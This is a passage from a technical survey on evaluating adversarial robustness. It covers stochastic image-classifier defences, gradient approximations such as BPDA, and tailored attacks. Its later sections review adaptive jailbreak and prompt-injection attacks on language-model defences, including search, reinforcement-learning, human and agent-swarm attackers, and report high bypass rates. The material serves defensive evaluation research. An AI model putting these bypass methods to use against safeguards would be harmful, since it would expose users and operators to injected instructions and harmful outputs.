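Even without an attack, requiring a correct answer on all ten runs lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. Comparing the worst-of-10 result under attack with ordinary accuracy would therefore attribute a 68-point fall to the attack, whereas applying the worst-of-10 rule to both gives a fall of 54 points. If every image had the same 90.98% chance of being classified correctly on each run, only 39% would have been correct on all ten, so the errors must be concentrated on a minority of difficult images.

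Even this control is not fully matched, because the attacked images had ten runs at each of up to 150 steps, while the baseline covers only ten runs. Kassis and colleagues give less basis for comparison, because the no-attack accuracy they list beside each worst-of-N result always comes from a single run, even when the attacked images had up to 128 runs per step.

A matched control would work as follows:

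1. Count every run on which the attack could have succeeded, including tests at intermediate steps.
2. Give each original image the same number of runs, with fresh draws and the same scoring rule.
3. Repeat this with a new random change of the allowed size at each step, because the attack also submits a slightly different image each time.
4. Report both controls beside the attack.

If the controls score almost as low as the attack, the result is evidence that the defence makes occasional mistakes, which matters to its users, but not that the attack found anything. The controls need no gradients, but at 1,000 runs per image they still take a lot of compute. Testing only saved images avoids most of this compute, since 50 runs of the attacked image then require only 50 runs of the original.

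### How far the scores vary

Du and colleagues repeated an evaluation of DiffPure three times on the same 60 images. With one run per image, robust accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33%, a difference of six images. With 50 runs per image, it ranged from 55.00% to 58.33%, a difference of two images, and the standard deviation fell from 5.36 to 1.67 percentage points. Three repeats are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely, but theory also predicts that it falls with more runs per image.

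They recommend 50 runs for CIFAR-10 as a compromise between stability and computation. This gives a stable result for most images, but not for those where the vote is close. If the defence classifies an image correctly 55% of the time, a majority vote over 51 runs would still get it wrong about 24% of the time.

Stable repeats on the same images do not mean that the score is accurate for other images. If the evaluator picks $n$ images at random and runs each one $R$ times, the variance of the average score is

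$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nR}$$

The first term comes from the choice of images and the second from the defence's randomness, so more runs reduce only the second. Suppose the defence classifies half the images correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. With 256 images, the 95% margin of error is about 6.1 percentage points with one run per image and 4.9 with 50, and further runs would barely reduce it.

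The approximate margins for the main results, treating each image as a pass or a fail, are:

| Result | Images | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kassis and colleagues, worst-of-10, 17.19% | 256 | ±4.6 points |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority vote, 39.45% | 256 | ±6.0 points |
| Du and colleagues, 50 runs, 42.75% | 510 | ±4.3 points |
| Du and colleagues, repeats on 60 images, 56.67% | 60 | ±12.5 points |

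The 22-point gap between worst-of-10 and majority vote is far too large to be sampling error. Sampling error could explain the gap between 39.45% and 42.75%, and the two studies also used different classifiers and numbers of runs, so these results give no reason to think that one study's attack was stronger.

Comparing two attacks is more sensitive when both run on the same images. If one attack breaks 20 images that the other misses, and the other breaks 17 that the first misses, the difference of three images is smaller than the standard deviation of about six that chance alone would produce. Rescoring saved images doesn't measure the randomness of the attack itself, so the evaluator should repeat the full attack on at least a subset of the images.

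### What a report must state

A reader can interpret a score for a stochastic defence only if the report gives:

- how many runs the deployed system makes for each answer, and how it combines them;
- how many submissions the attacker has, and whether the image may change between them;
- how often the attack tested its images, whether it stopped at the first error, and how it chose the image to save;
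- the scoring rule and the number of fresh runs behind the final score;
- the result for unattacked images with the same rule and number of runs;
- the number of images, the margin of error and the spread between repeats.

Publishing the number of correct runs for each saved image would let readers calculate the other scores. An accurate report of the worst-of-10 result on DiffPure would read, "The defence classified 17.19% of 256 images (±4.6 points) correctly in all of about 1,000 runs, ten at each of 100 attack steps. Accuracy without an attack was 89.06% on a single run, and there was no control with 1,000 runs."

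## Choosing between attacks built for other defences and attacks built for this one

Careful scoring cannot make up for an attack that does not suit the defence. Evaluators often borrow an attack from a paper about another defence, because the code exists and the attack has worked before. But it may have worked because of a property that the new defence lacks. Designing an attack for the new defence avoids this problem, but nobody yet knows whether that attack works on any defence.

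### When an attack's assumption no longer holds

The most common attack reused from other defences is BPDA with the identity function as its stand-in for the defence. It computes the gradient as if the defence had returned its input unchanged.

Suppose a defence inverts its input, turning a pixel value $x$ into $g(x)=1-x$, and its designers trained the classifier on inverted images. The score for the correct class is $2g(x)-0.7$. The input is 0.6, so $g(x)=0.4$ and the score is 0.1. The attacker may change the input by up to 0.08 and wants to make the score negative. If BPDA uses the identity as a stand-in for $g$ when it computes the gradient, it gets a slope of 2 and lowers the input, eventually to 0.52. The defence turns this into 0.48, and the score rises to 0.26. Every step makes the model more confident in the correct class, so the defence looks perfect, even though raising the input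 to 0.68 would have lowered the score to −0.06. A stand-in that also inverts its input would fix the attack.

More generally, let $v$ be the gradient of the loss at the processed image and $J$ the defence's Jacobian. A small BPDA step of size $\alpha$ changes the loss by about

$$\alpha\,v^{\top}J\,\mathrm{sgn}(v)$$

If $J$ is the identity, this is $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute slopes, the largest gain possible with a step of that size. For the inverting defence, it is the negative of that number. The gain can be close to zero if the defence removes most small changes or spreads them over other pixels.

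Papers usually state BPDA's assumption as $g(x)\approx x$, but the accuracy of BPDA's gradient depends on how the defence's output responds to small changes in the input, not on how closely the output resembles the input. A defence that brightens every pixel by 0.3 returns a very different image, yet its Jacobian is the identity, so BPDA's gradient is exact. A purifier can barely change an image and still have a Jacobian far from the identity.

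Du and colleagues measured how much this matters for purifiers on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy with scores averaged over 50 purifications.

| Purifier | BPDA, 8/255 per pixel | Exact gradient, 8/255 per pixel | BPDA, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | Exact gradient, $\ell_2$ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 86.08% | 41.76% | 89.80% | 77.65% |
| Discrete diffusion purifier | 76.47% | 35.48% | 85.10% | 68.23% |
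| Energy-based purifier, smooth units | 49.80% | 6.08% | 73.13% | 41.76% |

DiffPure's accuracy without an attack was about 93%, so an evaluator who ran only BPDA would have concluded that an attacker could barely reduce it. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, BPDA overstates robustness by less, but still by 12 to 31 percentage points.

The right choice of attack can differ even between closely related defences. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. Hyperprior is a compression network trained to keep its reconstructions close to the original image, and HiFiC is a similar network also trained to make them look realistic. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet under ten-step attacks with changes of up to 4/255.

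| Defence | No attack | Gradient through the defence | BPDA, identity | BPDA, trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 16.43% | 40.00% | 17.98% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

The trained stand-in is a network that learned to imitate the defence. Attacks that use it almost completely break Hyperprior, whose own gradient is useless to an attacker. On HiFiC, the defence's own gradient works best. An evaluator who had broken Hyperprior with identity BPDA and reused the attack on HiFiC would have overstated HiFiC's robustness by 33 points.

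Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic reconstructions make a defence genuinely harder to attack. Their longer runs show that the figures in the table are loose upper bounds on robust accuracy. On 5,000 images, the accuracy of the high-realism version of CRDR fell from 36.10% after ten steps to 19.22% after 400, which was still above the low-realism version's 7.68%.

Attacks built for one defence sometimes work very well against others. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list identity BPDA as ineffective against diffusion purifiers. But they also prepared adversarial examples on one diffusion purifier and tested them unchanged on eight other purifiers, including filters and JPEG compression. On average, 80.4% of the examples succeeded with changes of up to 4/255. All the systems used the same classifier, which probably helped,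 although examples prepared on weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers.

When a borrowed attack fails, either the defence or the mismatch could be responsible.

### Defences designed around a known attack

Some designers have deliberately violated BPDA's assumption. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) lists four properties that preprocessing should have: it leaves the classifier's answers unchanged, its output differs a lot from its input, it is random, and it is not differentiable. The paper presents two such functions, each combining a form of compression with a random operation, either rescaling and padding the image or dropping and displacing pixels. It reports attack success below 7%, even after 10,000 rounds of BPDA with EOT.

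This result shows that the defence stops the attack it was designed to stop. Tramèr and colleagues use an informal "no-free-lunch" rule to explain why that is weak evidence: for any attack, someone can build a defence that blocks it without being robust. The inverting defence above is an example.

A fair test would replace the identity with a stand-in that moves the pixels as the defence does, and average over the attacker's own random draws. Qiu and colleagues hoped that others would design adaptive attacks on their defence. They ran only targeted attacks and assumed that untargeted ones would fail too. That does not follow, because an attacker who accepts any wrong answer has an easier task.

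### Checking that a new attack works on something

If a new attack designed for one defence fails, the defence may be robust, or the attack may be unable to break any model.

In one of their attacks, Räber and colleagues ignored the classifier and tried to make the reconstruction differ as much as possible from the image, hoping that the distortion would cause misclassification. The attack left Hyperprior with 78.82% accuracy, slightly above its accuracy without an attack. It left JPEG with 68.67%, although BPDA with a trained stand-in had reduced JPEG to 5.19%. It left the high-realism version of CRDR with 55.67%. Someone who had tested only CRDR might have taken that figure for robustness, but the results on Hyperprior and JPEG show that the attack is weak.

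Carlini and colleagues recommend testing every new attack on other defences that are known to be broken and on models that the evaluator has broken on purpose. They also ask for the attack's source code, so that others can repeat the test. Both kinds of control need some thought:

- The broken defence should obstruct attacks in a similar way to the new one. An attack meant for discontinuous networks, for example, should bring k-Winners-Take-All close to zero. Success on an undefended classifier would show only that the code runs.
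- The deliberately weakened model should keep the new defence's structure. The evaluator could turn a purifier's noise down to almost nothing, or set a detector's threshold so that it never rejects an image. Accuracy under attack should then fall towards that of the undefended model.

If the new attack fails these tests, its failure on the new defence is not evidence that the defence is robust. An attack that passes can still fail on the full-strength defence for reasons that the weakened copy did not reproduce.

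In another control that is easy to copy, Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers and ran the attack again. With changes of up to 4/255 and 400 steps, accuracy was 78.92% with the real gradient and 79.22% with the random one. If an attack does no better with the real gradient than with a random one, the gradient isn't helping it.

### Additions that weaken an attack

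Attack designers often start with a standard method and add terms for a particular kind of defence. DiffAttack, for example, adds to the loss for the final answer a second loss that pushes partly purified images off their usual course at several steps.

Extra terms can interfere with the attack's real goal. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of the total slope. If the classification loss has a slope of −0.2 for some pixel and the added term has a slope of 0.5, the total is 0.3, so the attack raises a pixel that it should have lowered.

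Kassis and colleagues compared DiffAttack with the plain attack on DeiT-S, an ImageNet classifier, protected by DiffPure. They ran both attacks with their corrected gradients and the same perturbation limit of 4/255. Under a majority vote over eight purified copies, accuracy was 42.21% against DiffAttack and 32.81% against the plain attack, a difference of 24 images in 256. When any single error counted as a failure, accuracy was 25% and 21.09%, respectively.

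DiffAttack's additions did not weaken the attack on CIFAR-10. DiffAttack and the plain attack tied at 39.45% on DiffPure, and DiffAttack did better by six images on the guided purifier GDMP. The only clear difference between the two comes from one ImageNet model, though Kassis and colleagues call DiffAttack inferior. Their results, like their tests of DiffHammer, do justify their preference for starting with the plain attack. An evaluator who adds a term should run the attack with and without it, on the same images and with the same number of gradients.

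### TARO and an attack built for other purifiers

The robustness results in Wesego and Rooshenas's *TARO* depend on whether a borrowed attack suits the defence. The paper's purifiers clean an image by optimising it at test time. One test uses the low-frequency attack of Kassis and colleagues, which had defeated standard diffusion purifiers.

| Purifier | Type | Accuracy under the low-frequency attack |
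|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | Standard | 0.0% |
| DiffPure, rebuilt with another diffusion model | Standard | 0.0% |
| AAOpt | Optimises at test time | 85.41% |
| TARO-2-AA | Optimises at test time | 90.10% |

AAOpt, an earlier purifier by the same researchers, uses a learned model of attackers' changes. TARO-2-AA combines AAOpt with the new method. The results come from three trials with 64 images.

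Wesego and Rooshenas say that the attack was designed specifically for diffusion-based purification. They describe no changes to adapt it to purifiers that optimise the image, and do not state how its gradient passes through the optimisation. The attack lowered TARO-2-AA's accuracy by only 3 points, from about 93% on unaltered images. This could mean that the purifier is robust or that the attack's gradient was uninformative.

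The paper also shows how much the gradient can matter for such purifiers. The two versions of CLIPure, another purifier that optimises at test time, had reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0%. Both fell to 0.0% once the gradient included the missing second derivatives.

The main PGD tests approximate the purification by a single step when computing the gradient. TARO-2, the version without the learned model, had 88.27% accuracy under these tests but 71.09% under an AutoAttack run that followed the full optimisation. BPDA was even less informative, leaving another version, TARO-3-AA, at 93.04%, about half a point below its accuracy without an attack.

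Some of the evidence favours the defence. AAOpt and TARO-2-AA, the two purifiers in the low-frequency test, did not lose accuracy under the full AutoAttack run, scoring 85.54% and 87.50%. But that run used only 128 images, and the attack may not have been strong enough. An older purifier, Score-Opt-O, scored 74.22% under full AutoAttack but 64.96% in the PGD results. Full AutoAttack should lower accuracy more than PGD, so the higher score needs an explanation, even if differences in images or settings account for part of it.

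The low-frequency results therefore show that an attack that breaks standard purifiers can fail against these, but not that these purifiers resist low-frequency changes in general. An attack adapted to these purifiers would carry second derivatives through every optimisation step and pass a numerical gradient check. It should also reduce accuracy to zero once the evaluator removes the limit on visible change.

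### Thirteen defences, thirteen attacks

The best evidence for designing an attack around the defence is that Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Twelve of the thirteen design teams confirmed that the new evaluations were accurate.

These are some of the results on CIFAR-10. The limits on the attacker vary between defences.

| Defence | Accuracy reported | Accuracy under the new attack | Main change to the attack |
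|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 50.0% | 0.16% | Estimates a smooth gradient from 20,000 nearby points |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 57% | 5% | Removes numerically unstable steps and targets each wrong class |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | Uses larger and more steps, repeats, and finally a different attack |
| Mixup inference, adversarially trained | 57% | 43.9% | Averages gradients over the defence's random choices |
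| Classifier with one detector per class | 30% | 11% | Fools only the detector for the chosen wrong class |

Little of this would transfer from one row to another. Breaking the diverse ensemble only required running existing attacks properly. Its designers had tried several nearly identical attacks that ran for ten small steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and three repeats lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack succeeded on the remaining images.

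For a detector called The Odds are Odd, Tramèr and colleagues had to change the goal of the attack. The detector adds noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's scores change. Some standard attacks produce images that are more sensitive to noise than ordinary ones, and others produce images that are less sensitive, so the detector can flag both. The new attack instead picks an unaltered image $x^*$ from another class and minimises

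$$\|z(x')-z(x^*)\|_2^2$$

where $z$ gives the classifier's scores and $x'$ is the altered image. If the scores match those of an ordinary image, the altered image tends to react to noise like one. This reduced accuracy to 17%, and adding EOT reduced it to 0%. On a plain classifier without a detector, matching scores in this way would be a needless detour.

The new attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. The designers of the classifier with one detector per class had tried to fool all the detectors at once, although only the one for the predicted class can reject the image. Another team had attacked its own defence with four combined loss terms, two of which needed BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues broke that defence by finding an image that it confidently misclassified and then searching between that image and the original. They advise starting with ordinary gradient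 descent on the full defence and adding a component only when something simpler has failed.

They do not claim the ideas behind the defences are worthless. ME-Net, which discards random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 15% accuracy under attack, and removing its preprocessing from the attack's path did not lower this further. They infer that the trained network is itself somewhat robust.

### Fixed suites and tailored attacks

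A fixed suite such as AutoAttack gives every defence the same test, so its results are easy to reproduce and compare. But the same test is not equally hard for every defence, so it can rank the weakest one first. In Räber and colleagues' results, an evaluator who attacked every defence through its own gradient would rank Hyperprior first, with 78.84%. Under the best attack on each defence, Hyperprior comes last, with 0.98%.

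AutoAttack uses several kinds of attack, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. Tramèr and colleagues note that it had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied and only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. It also cannot be applied directly to many of the others, such as those that detect and reject inputs.

The results of tailored attacks, by contrast, depend on the evaluator's skill and how much time they spend. If one defence keeps 40% accuracy after a week's work on the attack and another keeps 30% after a month's, these results don't show which is more robust.

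The evaluator should therefore run both the attack suite and an attack tailored to the defence. The suite's result allows a comparison with earlier defences, but the designers' claim should be judged against the tailored attack's result. The report should describe the effort behind the tailored attack, including the attempts that failed. Tramèr and colleagues complain that earlier papers usually showed only the final, successful attack, so readers could not learn how to find one.

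Comparing the two results can also reveal problems with the tailored attack. If the suite succeeds on images where the tailored attack fails, the tailored attack still has a fault. If the tailored attack does no better than the suite on any image, the evaluator may not have adapted it to any part of the defence that matters.

### Attacks written by AI agents

Automation could make tailored attacks less dependent on a specialist's time, although Tramèr and colleagues ruled it out as a full substitute for attacks designed by hand. A language-model agent can write a different attack for each defence, unlike a fixed suite of attacks.

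In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how often such agents succeed. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of the real ones from research. With a stronger language model, it broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real defences (21%), so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real defences.

Those results are from March 2025, when an agent could already break about one real defence in five without a person designing the attack. Language models have improved greatly since then, so current agents would probably break more.

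### Combining attacks image by image

An evaluator with several attacks to report should combine them example by example, as the 2019 checklist recommends. If $c_a(x_i)$ is 1 when the model classifies image $x_i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise, robust accuracy over $n$ images is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a}c_a(x_i)\qquad\text{and not}\qquad\min_{a}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_a(x_i)$$

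The expression on the right picks the single attack with the best average. With ten images and two attacks that each break a different three, the two rules give very different answers:

| | Images 1–3 | Images 4–6 | Images 7–10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | Wrong | Correct | Correct | 70% |
| Attack B | Correct | Wrong | Correct | 70% |
| Either attack | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | 40% |

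If both attacks had broken the same three images, the combined accuracy would have been 70%. The averages alone don't determine the combined accuracy. If two attacks leave accuracies $r_1$ and $r_2$, the combined accuracy can be anywhere from $\max(0,\,r_1+r_2-1)$ to $\min(r_1,r_2)$.

DiffAttack and the plain attack both left DiffPure with 39.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If they broke the same images, DiffAttack's additions contributed nothing. If they broke partly different ones, running both would give a lower and more accurate figure. Räber and colleagues' main comparison uses the most effective single attack on each defence, so combining attacks could only lower their figures or leave them unchanged.

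For a stochastic defence, the minimum over many attacks also collects chance errors, so the evaluator should rescore the chosen images on fresh runs.

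## Applying these checks to language-model defences

Testing language-model defences requires tailored attacks as much as testing image-classifier defences does, but the attacks are harder to automate and their results harder to score. Research concentrates on two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce something its designers want it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. In a prompt injection, the user is honest and the attack comes from text planted by someone else.

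A system should usually refuse a jailbreak, but under a prompt injection it should ignore the planted instruction and still finish the user's task. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the share of user tasks completed, with and without an attack, alongside the attack success rate. A system that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but complete none of the user's tasks.

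### What changes when the input is text

PGD can change a pixel value slightly, from 100 to 102, but it can't change one word into another by a similarly small step. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient attack on language models, computes slopes for the numbers that represent each token (a word or part of one) and uses them to choose replacement tokens. Each replacement is a large change, so the slope predicts its effect poorly. With its usual settings, GCG makes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to optimise 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend attacks that work on the text directly.

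A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a warning sign of gradient masking, but a weaker one for language models, because it may only mean that gradients are a poor guide for attacks on text. The evaluator should therefore run both attacks on the undefended model before blaming the defence.

Text attacks also have no standard equivalent of the 8/255 limit. The threat model must instead specify which text the attacker can write, how many queries they can make and what output they see.

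Even without a defence, a language model's answers usually vary because it draws each token at random according to a list of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. Greedy decoding removes the randomness by always taking the most probable token. A person or a program also has to judge whether a written answer counts as a successful attack, whereas an image label is simply right or wrong.

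### The October 2025 study

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences of four kinds: special prompts, training on known attacks, filters that flag suspicious text, and secrets hidden from the attacker. (The last group consists of Data Sentinel and MELON.) They used four families of attacker, all of which repeatedly propose a text, score the result and build on the best attempts:

- **Gradient.** They ran GCG on one defence, RPO.
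- **Reinforcement learning.** As with Data Sentinel, the attacking language model had the method section of the defence's paper. It made five attempts per session, with feedback after each, and trained on 32 sessions per test case.
- **Search.** The search that beat MELON rewrote promising earlier attempts eight at a time, within the same limit of 800 queries per scenario. A separate language model scored the results from 1 to 10.
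- **Human.** More than 500 people entered the online competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes and let them watch what the agent did.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. The table omits the hidden-secret defences. The prompt-injection figures for prompts and filters are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Fixed" means a standard set of attacks or a single template.

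| Kind | Defence | Threat | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Spotlighting | Injection | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | Injection | 21% | 95% |
| Prompt | RPO | Jailbreak | – | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreak | – | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Injection | – | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Injection | 2% (designers' figure) | 96% |
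| Filter | Protect AI | Injection | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Injection | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Injection | 28% | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Injection | 0% | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues caution that these figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they tested each defence using the original paper's procedure. An attack on StruQ succeeds if the model prints a chosen phrase, whereas an attack on Circuit Breakers has to make the model give a harmful answer. The study is evidence that the original tests were too weak, but it does not rank the defences.

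The search also received each filter's confidence score. An attacker could get that score from a published filter by running a copy, but Model Armor is proprietary, so the search that produced its 90% result may have had more feedback than an outsider would get.

### Separating the defence from the model

The study's headline attack success rates against Spotlighting, which marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, are about 1% for fixed attacks and over 95% for search. The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Results for the same models without a defence show that Spotlighting contributed little. Each table cell gives the success rate of the fixed template, then that of the search.

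| Underlying model | No defence | Spotlighting | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 0%, 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 1%, 61% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 0%, 64% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 49% |

The template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not measure what any defence added. The search, however, succeeded 28 percentage points less often with Spotlighting than without it, a difference of about 22 of the 80 scenarios, which is more than chance would usually produce. This result is an exception to Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness. They expect a larger budget to defeat GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not test this.

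PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but it reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed with Gemini 2.5 Pro from 74% to 39%. The agent also completed 39% with Protect AI's filter, yet the search succeeded against that filter 90% of the time, so blocking harmless text more often does not by itself make a filter robust.

The twelve defences do not include systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any outside text. Nasr and colleagues skipped these because injections were bound to fail in most of their scenarios, and they add that such systems suit a limited set of tasks. Their results therefore provide little evidence about defences that restrict what an agent can do, as opposed to defences that try to recognise or ignore an attack.

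### Human testers

People and the search attacked the same system in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in all 29. Some successful human attacks needed far fewer queries.

The comparison favours the humans because many people attempted each scenario, but the search ran only once on each. If 300 people each had an independent 1% chance of success, the group would succeed 95% of the time. Individual results are closer to the search's. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

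The share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a defence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 28.8% without Spotlighting to 43.7% with it. This need not mean that Spotlighting weakened the agent, because the competition rewarded the shortest working text, which gave anyone who found one success a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions. To assess whether anyone can get past a defence, the evaluator should count broken scenarios and report how many people tried and for how long.

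Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defence. They also advise designers to spend time attacking their own system by hand, since designers are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

### Why fixed prompts and generic attacks fall short

A fixed set of attack prompts usually consists of texts that worked on an earlier model, so testing a new defence on them repeats the mistake of using an attack tuned to something else. Designers may also have trained the defence on similar texts, in which case a good result shows mainly that it recognises its training examples. Running GCG unchanged is a similar mistake, because its search does not account for the defence's design.

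Several other studies support the finding that fixed tests overstate how well defences work. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that in 2025 Zhan and colleagues bypassed each of eight published injection defences more than half the time. *PIArena* (2026) reports that defences effective on one benchmark often fail on others.

He and colleagues tested seven injection defences, most of them from the October 2025 study, on small open models. With Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These gaps may partly reflect the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable. Running both on the same 40 would have isolated the effect of adaptation.

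The word "adaptive" has two meanings. *PIPETTE* (2026) calls an attacker "defense-adaptive" if they know how the defence works and "iterative-adaptive" if they only revise their text after each response. An iterative attacker can succeed without knowing about the defence, but their failure is weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who knows how it works. The reinforcement-learning attacker in the October 2025 study was adaptive in both ways.

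### How much the attacker's ability matters

By November 2026, fixed prompt-injection tests were too easy for the strongest models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that these tests had been saturated since mid-2025. Fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a large public competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But replaying recorded human attacks is also a fixed test, so it gives little evidence of what the same people could do against the new model.

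To test whether the problem was solved, they built an attacker from 16 cooperating agents, which shared notes and could make up to 320 queries per scenario. In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker had to trigger a harmless action unrelated to the user's task. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded when Gemini 4 Argon ran the agents.

| Model under attack | Within 150 queries | Full budget |
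|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |

Attacking agents run by weaker Gemini models did not break Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 queries. An evaluator with only those attackers would have reported perfect robustness. Evaluators should therefore report the attacking model as well as the number of queries, and they may need to repeat tests that used last year's attacker.

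Resetting the attacker between scenarios can also make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers can learn from past successes. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker broke 65% of scenarios within 150 queries when it began with no recorded strategies and kept none, and 95% when it carried successful strategies from one scenario to the next.

Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to measure whether a model follows stray instructions, separately from whether it recognises harm. Gemini 4 Argon might refuse a damaging action, so the 34% does not measure how often it would carry one out. They also switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini. In a separate test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with those defences on, a version of their attacker broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 scenarios within 25 queries. That test used a much smaller query budget and a different attacking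 model, so it does not show how much the defences help.

### Newer defences under adaptive attack

Some recent defences have done much better in adaptive tests, though mostly in tests run by their own designers.

RETA, a model from He and colleagues, is trained to check at each step whether its next action follows from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on two underlying models. If every attack ran on the same 40 cases, those averages correspond to 7 and 9 successes in 240 trials. These results are encouraging, but a single case changes an individual attack's success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

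*CoER* (2026) describes a defence trained against an attacker that improves alongside it. Six attackers succeeded between 0.18% and 0.47% of the time, but their training had stopped before this test, so the next step would be to train a new attacker against the finished defence.

*AttriGuard* (2026) reports an attack search designed with knowledge of its defence. A larger query budget made the search more successful against older defences but not against AttriGuard, which is evidence that the attack had levelled off. The paper also warns against judging a defence by the median number of queries an attack needs, because the median covers only successful attacks. If an attack succeeds in 2 of 80 scenarios, using ten queries each time, the median is ten even though the defence held in the other 78.

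Defences outside the model may be stronger. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine configurations in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result supports filtering for secrets the system can check for, but provides little evidence about agents that can be tricked into sending an email.

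*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out how to test systems that control an agent's actions from outside. In these tests, the attacker knows the rules the system enforces, and the results include completed tasks, computing overhead and how often the system asks the user for approval. It would be evidence of progress over earlier defences if these systems withstood a strong attacker, but if they fail, the low attack success rates reported so far did not measure security.

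### One answer or many

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reports that most robustness tests of language models use greedy decoding and that their results are over-optimistic. Deployed systems often sample, and a model that refuses in its most probable answer can comply in a less probable one. Greedy decoding is still useful for finding faults in an attack, much like fixing the random seed of a stochastic defence.

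Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured the effect on 100 harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer was:

| Attack | Answers per request | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1 | 37% |
| None | 50 | 46% |
| GCG | 50 | 79% |

Asking 50 times without any attack worked better than running GCG and asking once. With 50 answers in both cases, the success rate was 79% with GCG and 46% without it, so GCG added 33 points. Evaluations of stochastic image defences need the same unattacked control.

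Sampling more answers per request can also reverse which model appears more robust. GCG succeeded less often against Gemma 3 1B (20%) than against Llama with one answer per request, but more often (87%) with 50. The extra sampling takes little computation, since one GCG step took about as much as 92 answers. However, an automatic grader scored the answers, and more answers give it more chances to flag a harmless one, so grading errors may account for part of the rise.

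Published comparisons often mix the two kinds of score. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a paper that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for GCG. The first figure counted a request as broken if the best of 392 answers was harmful, while the second used a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one in 392 is

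$$1-(1-0.01)^{392}\approx 0.98$$

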